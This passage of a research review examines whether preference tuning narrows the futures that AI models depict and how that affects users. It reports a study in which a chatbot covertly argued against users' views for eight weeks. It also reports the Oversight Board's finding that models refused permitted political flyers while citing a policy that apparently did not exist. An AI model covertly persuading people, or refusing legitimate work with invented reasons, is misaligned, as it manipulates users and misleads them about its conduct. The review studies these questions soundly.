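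The gender results don't fit the claim, because tuning moved the gender score a long way, and towards balance with two of the three reward models. Cai and colleagues confirmed the cause by training two reward models on the same pairs of pictures with opposite labels, one always favouring the man and the other always favouring the woman. Tuning on the first raised the generator's gender score from 0.80 to 0.96, and tuning on the second lowered it to 0.31. Preferences can therefore shift the gender balance of a generator's output in either direction, even when the original training material leaned heavily one way.

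A related experiment in *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left the image generator unchanged. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the random noise that each picture starts from, to raise the picture's score from a reward model. The prompts, such as a request for a photo of a doctor at work, didn't mention race or gender. With two reward models trained on human preferences, more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people changed to show people a classifier labelled as White.

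This isn't preference tuning, because the generator learned nothing, but it shows which way such rewards would push a generator during training. Not all of that push comes from preferences, since CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions and not on people's preferences, turned 26% of the women into men when Abdel Magid and colleagues used it for the scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) offers stronger evidence that preferences cause a different bias. It reports that reward models favour attractive faces whatever the caption, and suggests that this bias arises in preference training, since many of the reward models started out as CLIP.

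Finished image generators can also give little variety for reasons unrelated to preferences. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found that SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell each produced surprisingly similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. Both are faster versions of other generators, trained to make a picture in fewer steps, and that extra training may have reduced their variety.

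### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives a base model and its tuned versions the same requests about the future, and a search of recent preprints found no other study that does. Lantta examined depicted futures, as did Fazelpour and Magnani, but neither study included an untuned model. The studies that isolate the effect of tuning, by comparing models before and after it, did not examine depictions of the future.

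Similar futures from tuned models don't show that tuning made them similar. In the video experiment, White people appeared in roughly nine out of ten videos from the three tuned versions, and the proportion was about the same before tuning. Someone who saw only the tuned versions might well blame the raters. Similarly, if 90% of a tuned assistant's futures have an elected government, the reason might be that raters preferred those answers, or that 90% of the base model's futures already had one. An audit of the finished assistant would give the same result in both cases.

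Models may also have learned the hopeful, technological future from forecasts and company brochures in their training text, or from example answers during SFT. A product's hidden instructions might tell it to be positive. The wording of the request could also lead to this kind of answer, since "Describe a probable future in 2050" resembles the title of a consultant's report. Differences between assistants are just as ambiguous. For example, Gemini almost never mentions tradition, which might be due to its raters, its training text or its shorter answers.

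The missing study would be feasible for text, using the published versions of Olmo 3. The main difficulty is getting comparable answers. A base model may not answer a bare request, so every version should receive the same opening of a document to continue, such as the first line of an essay about daily life in 2050. Fortier and colleagues used a similar method when they had base models complete metaphors after an assistant's opening words. The opening would influence the futures that the models describe, so the researchers would need several openings, including some from fiction. They would also have to give the tuned versions an ordinary request, to check that the document format hadn't restored variety that users never see.

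After that, readers could apply the coding scheme for depicted futures. If a kind of society appeared in 20% of the base model's futures and 10% of a tuned version's, the researchers would need about 200 usable descriptions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Four versions (the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) would require about 800, more than seven times as many as Lantta coded.

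A second experiment could reverse the preference labels, as the video study did. Researchers would write pairs of equally good descriptions of 2050, one with private employers and one with common ownership, and tune two copies of a model on opposite choices. If the copies then described different societies in response to new requests, that would show that preference tuning can change the futures a model depicts. How much companies' actual preference data have changed those futures would still depend on what the data contain.

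## What exposure does to the people who use the models

Even if tuning narrows the futures that models depict, people who read about those futures won't necessarily think more alike. A reader can disagree with a description of 2075 or forget it. In the main experiments on users, people wrote essays and stories, brainstormed, or discussed politics with a model, but none of them described a future society. These experiments show fairly clearly that people who use the same model produce more similar work, but it is much less certain that the people themselves become more alike.

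### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023) make the most relevant comparison in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 writers, who produced 300 essays on topics such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When using a model, the writer could press tab to see five continuations, then accept, edit or reject them.

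The writers relied on both models about equally. They accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the time, and the models contributed about a third of each essay's text. Padmakumar and He had a language model summarise every essay as a list of key points so they could compare the arguments. They then measured how much the points overlapped between essays on the same topic, and grouped similar points to see what share were distinct.

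| Measure | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |

Essays written with the tuned model shared significantly more sequences of words with each other than essays written with the base model or without a model. The effect was small, with only 8% more overlap than when people wrote alone. The base model made no significant difference. A measure based on embeddings showed the same pattern.

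The extra similarity came from the model's text. The tuned model's five suggestions overlapped nearly twice as much as the base model's (0.20 against 0.11). The phrases writers typed themselves were about as varied as when they worked alone, and their own key points were equally varied with either model. There was therefore no sign that the writers had begun to think alike, even though their essays were more similar. Padmakumar and He caution that repeated use might have a different effect, because each essay took only about 15 minutes.

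The experiment suggests that the kind of model matters, and that sharing a model isn't enough to make people's essays alike. But it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because text-davinci-003 had also been through other training, and OpenAI had built it on a newer base model than davinci.

### Individual gains and collective losses

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

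Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%, where usefulness meant roughly how publishable a story was. The gains went mainly to writers who scored lower on a creativity test that asks people to list ten words as different from each other as possible. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups.

The stories by people with access to GPT-4's ideas were also more alike. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the average of the other stories in their group, stories scored 0.87 points higher than unaided ones when writers could get one idea, and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Some of the increase may reflect a shared style rather than similar plots. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2024 that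 ideas from different ChatGPT users were also less distinct from one another. Neither experiment included a base model, so they can't show what tuning contributed.

The average quality of a group's plans can rise while their variety falls. Suppose a town asks ten residents for plans for elder care in 2075. Working alone, they produce ten different plans, each rated 6 out of 10. An assistant then offers each of them the same plan, a robot nurse in every home, which is rated 8. Seven residents adopt it and three keep their own. The average rating rises from 6 to 7.4, but the town now has four different plans instead of ten. Because seven of the ten residents have the same plan, the effective number of plans is 2.6.

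A resident has little reason to refuse the robot nurse, because she would lose two points and the benefit of one more alternative would go mostly to the town. She may not notice the loss of variety, because she sees only her own plan. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

Whether the group is worse off depends on what it needs. The town has gained if it wants one good plan, but it has lost if it wants to compare alternatives or if robot nurses turn out not to work. The raters in the experiment judged the stories separately, so the results don't show how much readers would mind a collection of similar ones.

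### Later studies of shared assistance

The finding has held up in later research, though the average effect is modest. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more similar to the rest of its group than a random piece of unaided work is to the rest of its own about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

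AI assistance narrowed people's ideas most when they had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport, not listing creative uses for a paperclip. A request for twenty ways to organise elder care in 2075 is more like the transport problem, so it might be one of the tasks most affected. The analysis also found a small loss of variety in essays and artworks published after AI tools became common, but that evidence is weaker because other things changed over the same period.

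How people use a model makes a considerable difference. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, the AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, on embedding measures, than the versions people submitted. Editing therefore restored much of the variety, but the final AI-assisted versions were still significantly more alike than unaided work on 19 of 28 embedding tests. Participants had diversified the wording more than the underlying narrative and style.

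Some kinds of assistance may not narrow ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who used a model that asked them questions ended up with more varied ideas than they had started with. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) modified Doshi and Hauser's experiment by drawing the ideas from a range of AI personas, and found no significant rise in similarity. But with only 97 writers, it could easily have missed a small increase.

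Most of this research compares AI users with people working alone, but people also take ideas from each other. Lai, Beaty and colleagues therefore compared 72 people working with an AI to 68 pairs of people. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A* that the AI users produced more ideas, but the human pairs' ideas were more diverse, and the advantage of a human partner grew as the work went on.

### After people stop using the model

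If the similarity comes only from text that the model supplies, the similarity should disappear when people work without the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* with 61 university students. Every day for a week, the students listed unusual uses for an object and solved a practical problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Thirty-one of them used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, while the other 30 worked alone. Nobody had help on day 1, on day 7 or in a follow-up on day 30. The table shows how similar the listed uses were within each group, where a higher score means more alike.

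| Day | Worked alone throughout | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no help | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, no help | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, no help | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group had better ideas while using the tool, but that advantage was largely gone by day 7. Their ideas were still more alike on day 30. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety outlasts the use of the tool.

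However, a lasting effect should be strongest soon after people stop using ChatGPT, but the gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7. On another of the study's measures, the area that a group's ideas cover on a map of meanings, the two groups were the same on day 7. The follow-up had only one task, listing uses for a sponge. Each student's ideas also appear in many of the comparisons, so a test that treats the comparisons as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

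De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike on later tasks, but this evidence comes from only a few studies, and they told Dolan that it is preliminary. They suggest that the AI's ideas, like any examples seen before a creative task, tend to constrain what people think of next.

Other research has found lasting effects on performance, which is separate from variety. Kumar and colleagues (2024) warn that help from a language model may hinder people's creative work when they later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. If the same happened with open-ended questions, former users might settle for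 the first future that came to mind, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A model could also change what people believe without writing any of their text. The best test of slow influence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

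Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is evidence against the idea that defaults steadily reshape opinion just because people use chatbots so much. The covert chatbot presented arguments for a conclusion, while a story in which everyone happens to have an employer contains no argument. The shift was probably small partly because the policy rarely came up. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. Similarly, a model's default future can reach only people whose requests involve the future.

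The effect of an open conversation may not last either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views by 12.9 points immediately afterward, but the effect had fallen to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong persuasion measured in such studies has not appeared in the real world.

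Exposure can also change how confident people are in their positions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. An AI instructed to strengthen people's views did not do so.

### Opinions about a policy and ideas about the future

These results don't settle whether models narrow the futures that people can imagine. A survey question about a policy names the policy, while imagining a future depends on which possibilities come to mind unprompted. Someone might support a higher minimum wage before and after eight weeks with a chatbot and never think of a society without employers. Her survey answers would show no change, and they wouldn't reveal that this possibility had never occurred to her.

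People also tend to have opinions about current economic policy, and they hear other views from friends and the news. Far fewer have a detailed picture of 2075. People might therefore accept a model's version of that year more readily, or care so little about it that they soon forget it. The policy experiment can't show which is more likely.

The average shift in a group's opinion can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose half of a group expects 20% of adults in 2075 to have an employer, and the other half expects 80%. If a model leads everyone to expect 50%, the group's average stays the same but the disagreement disappears. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed people with opposite views in opposite directions, whereas a default future would push everyone towards the same picture. To detect this loss of variety, researchers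 would have to measure how much people differ, as the co-writing experiments did.

Writing about a future with a model's help may influence people more than reading about one. Padmakumar and He cite work by Jakesch and colleagues, who found that writing with a model set up to favour one side of an issue can change the writer's views. Researchers might therefore learn more by studying novelists and planners who draft futures with an assistant than by studying people who ask once about 2075.

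None of these experiments recorded the futures that people imagined before and after using a model, so they can't test Fazelpour and Magnani's argument that narrow depictions could damage hope. Researchers could test it by extending Padmakumar and He's design. Participants would first describe everyday life in 2075 without help. They would then spend several weeks writing about the future with a base model, with a tuned version of it, or alone, and describe 2075 again a week and a month after they stopped. Readers would apply the coding scheme for depicted futures to all the descriptions.

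If the tuned group's societies became more alike than the base group's, and stayed that way, tuning would have narrowed what people imagine, not only what they write with help. The researchers should also ask participants to list as many kinds of society as they can, because someone whose first answer is the robot nurse may still be able to think of five alternatives.

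## Which narrowing is intended and which is a loss

Some of the variety that tuning removes isn't worth keeping. If a model predicts a sea-level rise of half a metre in one answer and fifty metres in the next, its developer should want tuning to remove the second prediction. But the developer has no such reason to want every story set in 2100 to show the same society. Measures of variety can't be used to distinguish these cases, so someone has to decide what should vary for each kind of request.

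### The same variation can be good or bad

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variation is neither good nor bad until one knows what the task is for. The framework covers four purposes:

- For factual accuracy, answers should agree, and variation usually means that some of them are wrong.
- For usefulness to the person asking, variation is usually welcome, as in brainstorming.
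- For fair representation, sameness is the failure, because it erases or stereotypes groups of people.
- For safety, answers should stay within the same limits however someone words the request.

Even a factual task can leave room for variety. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, note that solutions to a mathematics problem may use different methods but should reach the same answer. A single request can also have several purposes, as in Dhingra's example, "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Every answer should get the drug interactions right and avoid dangerous doses, but also offer a range of treatments.

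The table applies this approach to four requests about the future.

| Request | What should stay the same | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of sea level in 2100 | The estimate, its margin of error and the assumptions behind it | The wording, at most |
| A story set in 2100 | Whatever the user specified | Plot, characters and social arrangement |
| Advice on a country's constitution | Facts about the law and about how similar systems have worked | The options, and the values for judging them |
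| A future that glorifies mass killing | The refusal to glorify it | The other help on offer |

A model that always predicted a sea-level rise of exactly 60 centimetres would be consistent but overconfident, and Dhingra counts overconfidence as a failure too. Scientists are uncertain about the figure, so each answer should give a range.

The constitution is the hardest case because all four purposes apply. Two rival parties who ask the same question shouldn't get opposite recommendations by chance, so each answer should include a range of options with their track records. If that list always started from the American constitution, accurate facts wouldn't make up for the traditions it left out.

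Limits on writing about mass killing should apply only to glorifying it. A novelist may need to depict a genocide in 2100 in order to write against it, and a model that refused all such requests would block her warning as well as propaganda. Dhingra describes a softer alternative to refusal, called safe completion, in which the model leaves out the harmful part but still helps with the person's underlying aim.

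Dhingra acknowledges that the framework reveals conflicts between purposes but does not resolve them. In the constitutional advice, choosing between accuracy and representation is a political judgement. Accuracy might favour the systems with the longest records, while representation might favour including traditions with much less evidence behind them.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The question "What should work look like in 2075?" has no correct answer, and people will disagree about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model could reflect such disagreement.

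An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, typically within one reply. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add limits for safety. If asked about work in 2075, the model might describe employees working a shorter week, a basic income that makes jobs optional, worker-owned firms, and something close to today's arrangements.

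Such a list can make a marginal view look as well supported as a common one. The reply could include how much support each view has, but Sorensen and colleagues note that this is difficult for models. The definition also works poorly for questions about the distant future because it depends partly on what people accept today. A list of reasonable political systems written in 1800 would probably have left out any in which women could vote.

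A steerably pluralistic model faithfully answers from whichever perspective the user names. A user could ask it how a trade unionist, a Catholic bishop or a libertarian would answer the question about work. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label can produce a stereotype, such as a trade unionist who cares only about pay. Training can also weaken steerability, as the one-sided experiments showed.

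*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a kind of steerable pluralism, but the user may never have chosen the perspective a personalised model adopts. If an assistant infers from earlier chats that someone likes private flats and office jobs, it may keep describing a future with both. Dhingra warns of a similar filter bubble in recommendations.

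A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Suppose that 60% of a population wants to work shorter weeks for an employer and 2% wants a society without employers. If a thousand people asked the model, about 600 would get the first answer and about 20 the second. Researchers need this when they use a model to simulate a survey. It is much less useful to someone who asks once, because she sees a single answer and cannot tell that others were possible.

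Popular views would also appear often even when harmful, unless the developer ruled them out. Somebody also has to choose the population, and for questions about work in 2075, the people with the most at stake are mostly too young to survey or not yet born. Sorensen and colleagues add that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how common each answer is.

Current tuning seems to reduce this third kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues gave base models and their tuned versions an international opinion survey and a personality questionnaire, then compared their answers with people's. In nearly every case, the base model's spread of answers was closer to the human one. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance from Japanese opinion was 0.33 for the base version of Gemma and 0.51 for the tuned version. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, the distance from American opinion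 rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The one exception was a GPT-3 comparison in which the team couldn't confirm that one model was the base of the other. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

Some of the variety lost between replies may now appear within each reply. Dhingra reports that current models tend to combine several views in one reply instead of giving different replies on different runs, citing work that includes *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). That paper used a language model to label replies as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". If half of a base model's replies are "yes" and half are "no", and its tuned version always explains both sides, the variety between replies has disappeared, but each reader sees two views instead of one. For the question about work, this could well be an improvement. Fiction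 can't make up for the loss in the same way, because a story usually has to take place in one society.

### The argument that homogenisation is a safety problem

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI safety researchers should treat loss of variety as a central concern. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Models leave out what is rare. Their training data under-represent minorities, the models exaggerate whatever is common in the data, and post-training narrows them further.
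2. Rare cases matter. They lead to discoveries, they include dangers such as the unusual situations that defeat a self-driving car, and they include the lives of people whom society overlooks.
3. Stories affect how people understand themselves, so people who keep seeing similar ones become less able to imagine alternatives.
4. Many small losses of this kind could gradually take away human influence over culture, and harms that look minor today can become catastrophic.
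5. Developers have no reliable way to increase variety, and the training meant to make models safe is reducing it.

Rios-Sialer considers some loss of variety desirable. A model that never produces toxic text, for example, has been through "healthy mode collapse". Rios-Sialer's worry is "emergent homogenization", an unintended loss of variety that comes with the intended one.

The first premise has good support, though the research on Olmo 3 suggests that training on example answers often matters more than training on preferences. In a separate test, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. Three AI judges scored 201 stories from 0 to 1 on several features. The average was 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple, and 0.73 for a female nurse and 0.02 for a male one. The test had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether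 tuning caused this.

Some rare outputs are valuable, but a base model's rambling is also rare. An unusual traffic situation, for example, matters because someone could die in it. So rarity alone doesn't show which lost outputs were valuable, and a developer needs another reason to keep a particular kind of future in the model's outputs.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise, for which the evidence is thin. People who use the same model produce more similar work, but there are only tentative signs that their ideas stay alike after they stop using it. The fourth premise adds an analogy with social networks, whose recommendation algorithms are said to have increased polarisation and, in some cases, contributed to violence. The analogy is awkward because polarisation makes groups less alike, which is the opposite of what a shared default would do.

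*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) makes the more modest argument that societies solve problems and adapt better when their members think in different ways. A loss of variety can therefore matter even if nobody's imagination shrinks, as in the town whose residents could think of other plans for elder care but mostly adopted the robot nurse. This is a practical reason to preserve variety, but it doesn't show that homogenisation is among the gravest risks from AI.

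### Predictable defaults and fringe views

One reply is that predictable answers protect users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the reasoning behind the company's published rules for how its models should behave, defends defaults because they let people anticipate what a model will do without writing detailed instructions. It also counts less variation across similar prompts as a benefit of specific rules. Dhingra notes that businesses often want predictable answers too, since a company's chatbot fails if it gives customers conflicting answers.

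Predictability is a good reason for a model to be consistently honest and careful about medical doses, but not for its stories to all have the same government. Users can rely on a model to follow their instructions and avoid dangerous advice even if they can't guess who will rule the city in its next story. On an open policy question, a model could be predictable by always saying that people disagree and describing the main positions.

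Another objection is that an even spread gives fringe views undue weight. Suppose people give five different answers to the question about work in 2075, and only 1% of respondents favour forced labour for debtors. A model that gave each answer equally often would recommend forced labour 20% of the time, twenty times its share of support. Part of Rios-Sialer's formula for increasing variety rewards equal shares, but another part lets people name features the model should avoid. The objection therefore counts against equal shares without such limits.

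Someone still has to choose the features and the limits, and Rios-Sialer admits that this choice is always opinionated. An earlier version of the paper, *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization* (2026), argues that the change that most increases diversity isn't the one that most helps under-represented groups. So a developer who asks only for "more variety" hasn't decided which under-represented groups to help.

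### Can users simply ask for something else?

In practice, the most important reply is that users can ask for alternatives. OpenAI describes defaults as a starting point that people can override, including by asking for a different point of view.

A specific request can usually override a model's default if the model remains steerable. Rios-Sialer tested this by starting some of the nurse stories with "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", and the score for a male nurse rose to 0.87. The model still sometimes reverted to a female nurse. In one story, Marcus is marrying Sarah, but Sarah works the double shifts in uniform.

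Asking helps less with what Dhingra calls "unknown unknowns", where people need perspectives they wouldn't know to request. Someone who asks what work should look like in 2075 and reads about a shorter office week has no reason to think anything is missing.

A user can get alternatives without naming one, by asking for "five very different answers". But she would have to suspect that the first answer was only one of several, and the model would choose which five she saw. When Lantta repeatedly asked chatbots for another future, nearly all the descriptions still shared an optimistic view of technology. Being able to ask therefore gives some protection to curious people, but little to someone who takes the first answer as complete.

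A default could help her with little downside. The assistant could say that the question is open and briefly describe a few different answers, which is a short form of Overton pluralism. In a story, such a list would get in the way, so the variety would have to come from giving different societies to different users, or to the same user on different days.

### What OpenAI's rules say about contested questions

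OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates hard rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, from defaults, which users and developers can change. The hard rules mostly forbid help with serious harm. The spec acknowledges that its defaults won't suit every user or context.

On contested questions, the rules set an impartial default but let users ask for a particular side. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists two user-level rules: a model should assume an objective point of view, and it should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. OpenAI's 2026 explanation adds that a model can adapt its tone to the conversation without being asked, but should change its objectivity only when someone explicitly requests it, so that the change is visible. The company also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately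 compromise objectivity.

If a user asked about work in 2075, the rules would seem to call for a balanced answer, followed by a one-sided case for worker-owned firms if the user then asked for one. This is close to Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism on request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. The notes list no change to the rules on contested opinions.

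The Spec's rules still leave a lot to interpretation. OpenAI called the document "inherently underspecified" when comparing it with the public's preferences. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec, and OpenAI says its released models don't yet follow it fully.

Models can also be narrower than any published rule requires. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models for political flyers criticising various leaders. Models sometimes refused to criticise Mohammed bin Salman or Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board found no sign that such a policy existed, and it warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused.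 In fiction about 2100, a similar habit could remove protest against some governments but not others.

Some narrowing of depicted futures may be deliberate. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec lists desired traits such as "rational optimism", which could make hopeful futures more common in the output of OpenAI's models. The Spec can't explain why Gemini's and DeepSeek's descriptions of 2050 were mostly hopeful too.

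A rule about objectivity also applies to one conversation at a time, so a model could follow it every time someone asked about politics and still give every story set in 2100 the same government. Rios-Sialer suggests that safety reports could include measures of diversity for stated prompts and features, which outsiders could check by sampling the model themselves. For depicted futures, a company might report how often each form of government appears in a thousand stories set in 2100, and say which of the missing forms it meant to exclude.

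## Ways to restore variety and what they cost

Suppose a company checks a thousand of its model's stories set in 2100 and finds the same form of government in 950 of them. It can change the prompts the model receives, which is cheap and works on a model that has already been trained, or it can change the training. Either way, it has to check that the new answers are still good and safe, because tuning removed bad answers along with unusual ones.

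### Why raising the temperature helps little

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A higher temperature weakens the preference for likely tokens. At a temperature of 2, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1.

Raising the temperature isn't enough when the odds are extreme. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. In some tests of this kind, the most likely token led the runner-up by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Turning those odds into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2, which would still leave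 odds of about 1,100 to 1.

In longer answers, a high temperature damages the text before it adds much variety. A description of 2075 may contain a few words that settle who governs and several hundred that only need to make sense, and raising the temperature makes the choice of every word more random. Slocum and colleagues print two-sentence stories that a DPO-tuned model wrote about a doctor and a close relative. At the normal temperature, both examples are about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At 1.4, one example has a different doctor and a sister, and the other breaks down into invented words and what looks like computer code.

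### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* changes only the request. It asks for several answers at once, each with a probability. For life in 2075, such a prompt could read:

> Generate five descriptions of everyday life in 2075, each about 200 words. For each one, give the probability that you would write it in reply to the request "Describe everyday life in 2075", not the probability that such a future will happen.

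The last sentence is needed because the probability of a future, unlike that of a joke, could mean how likely it is to happen as well as how likely it is as a reply. Without that sentence, the model might produce a forecast. Someone who wants less familiar futures can add "Include only descriptions with a probability below 0.05." In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering such a limit produced more varied answers.

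The method assumes that a narrowed model's most likely reply depends on the form of the request. If someone asks for a joke about coffee, the most likely reply is one particular joke, which typicality bias may have helped make dominant. If someone asks for five jokes, the most likely reply is a list, which usually contains different jokes. Asking for probabilities as well should lead the model to reproduce something like the spread of jokes in its original training text.

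The researchers tested several models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes. They collected 30 answers to each prompt. In a separate study, people rated pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
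| Poems, embeddings (0 to 100) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

When the prompt asked for a list of responses with their probabilities, variety on the embedding measure rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary requests. Asking for a list without probabilities produced most of that gain, from 59% of it for stories to 89% for jokes. However, people who compared the plots of the stories found those from a plain list hardly more varied than those from separate requests, and noticed a difference only when the prompt asked for probabilities. Variety in plot is also more relevant to depicted futures than variety in the style of poems.

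The researchers report that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without harming safety or factual accuracy. Quality fell somewhat with the standard prompt, more in small models than in large ones. Having the model think step by step before answering avoided this loss and increased variety further. Asking for too many answers at once also lowers their quality. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, which is encouraging for today's much stronger models. A company should be most careful with very low probability limits, because they draw out the kind of answer that tuning has made rare, sometimes for good reason.

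### Models that can describe a spread but not draw from it

Results from Jang and colleagues help explain why such prompts work. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions and tried eight ways to make it draw one answer per call, including warnings about its bias and step-by-step reasoning. The average error ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, where 0 means a perfect match with the target and 1 means no overlap. When they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, either as probabilities or as a list of examples, the error was 0.03.

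That contrast makes description look easier than it usually is, because the target was in the prompt and the model had little to do except repeat it. In a harder test, the model had to estimate the distribution of answers itself for 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Its error was 0.22 when it described the distribution once, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people. Verbalized Sampling did about as well as the single description.

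A tuned model can therefore still retain information about answers that it almost never gives, as Verbalized Sampling assumes. But telling it to pick a future at random probably won't work. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to choose 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. A company that wants different users to see different societies would do better to have the model list several with probabilities, use an ordinary random-number generator to pick one, and have the model describe it. The company would still have to decide whether the draw should follow the model's probabilities, which would still favor common futures, or give every future on the list an equal chance.

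Jang and colleagues note that such methods are limited to answers to which the model already assigns some probability, and they did not test long answers. A model might list a monarchy, a company town and a street whose residents own its machines in common, then describe much the same daily life in all three.

They also found that rewording a request can restore some variety. On five open-ended survey tasks, paraphrasing the question for each call raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changing only spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Real people word their requests differently, so experiments that send the same prompt many times may understate the variety that a population sees.

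### Preferring rare good answers to common poor ones

Prompts leave the narrowed model as it is, and they help only if someone uses them. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) instead changes the pairs of answers that the model learns from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build each pair in five steps:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to one request.
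2. A reward model scores every answer.
3. A cut-off, ρ, sorts out the best and worst answers. At ρ = 30%, an answer counts as good if its score is in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and as poor if it is in the bottom 30%.
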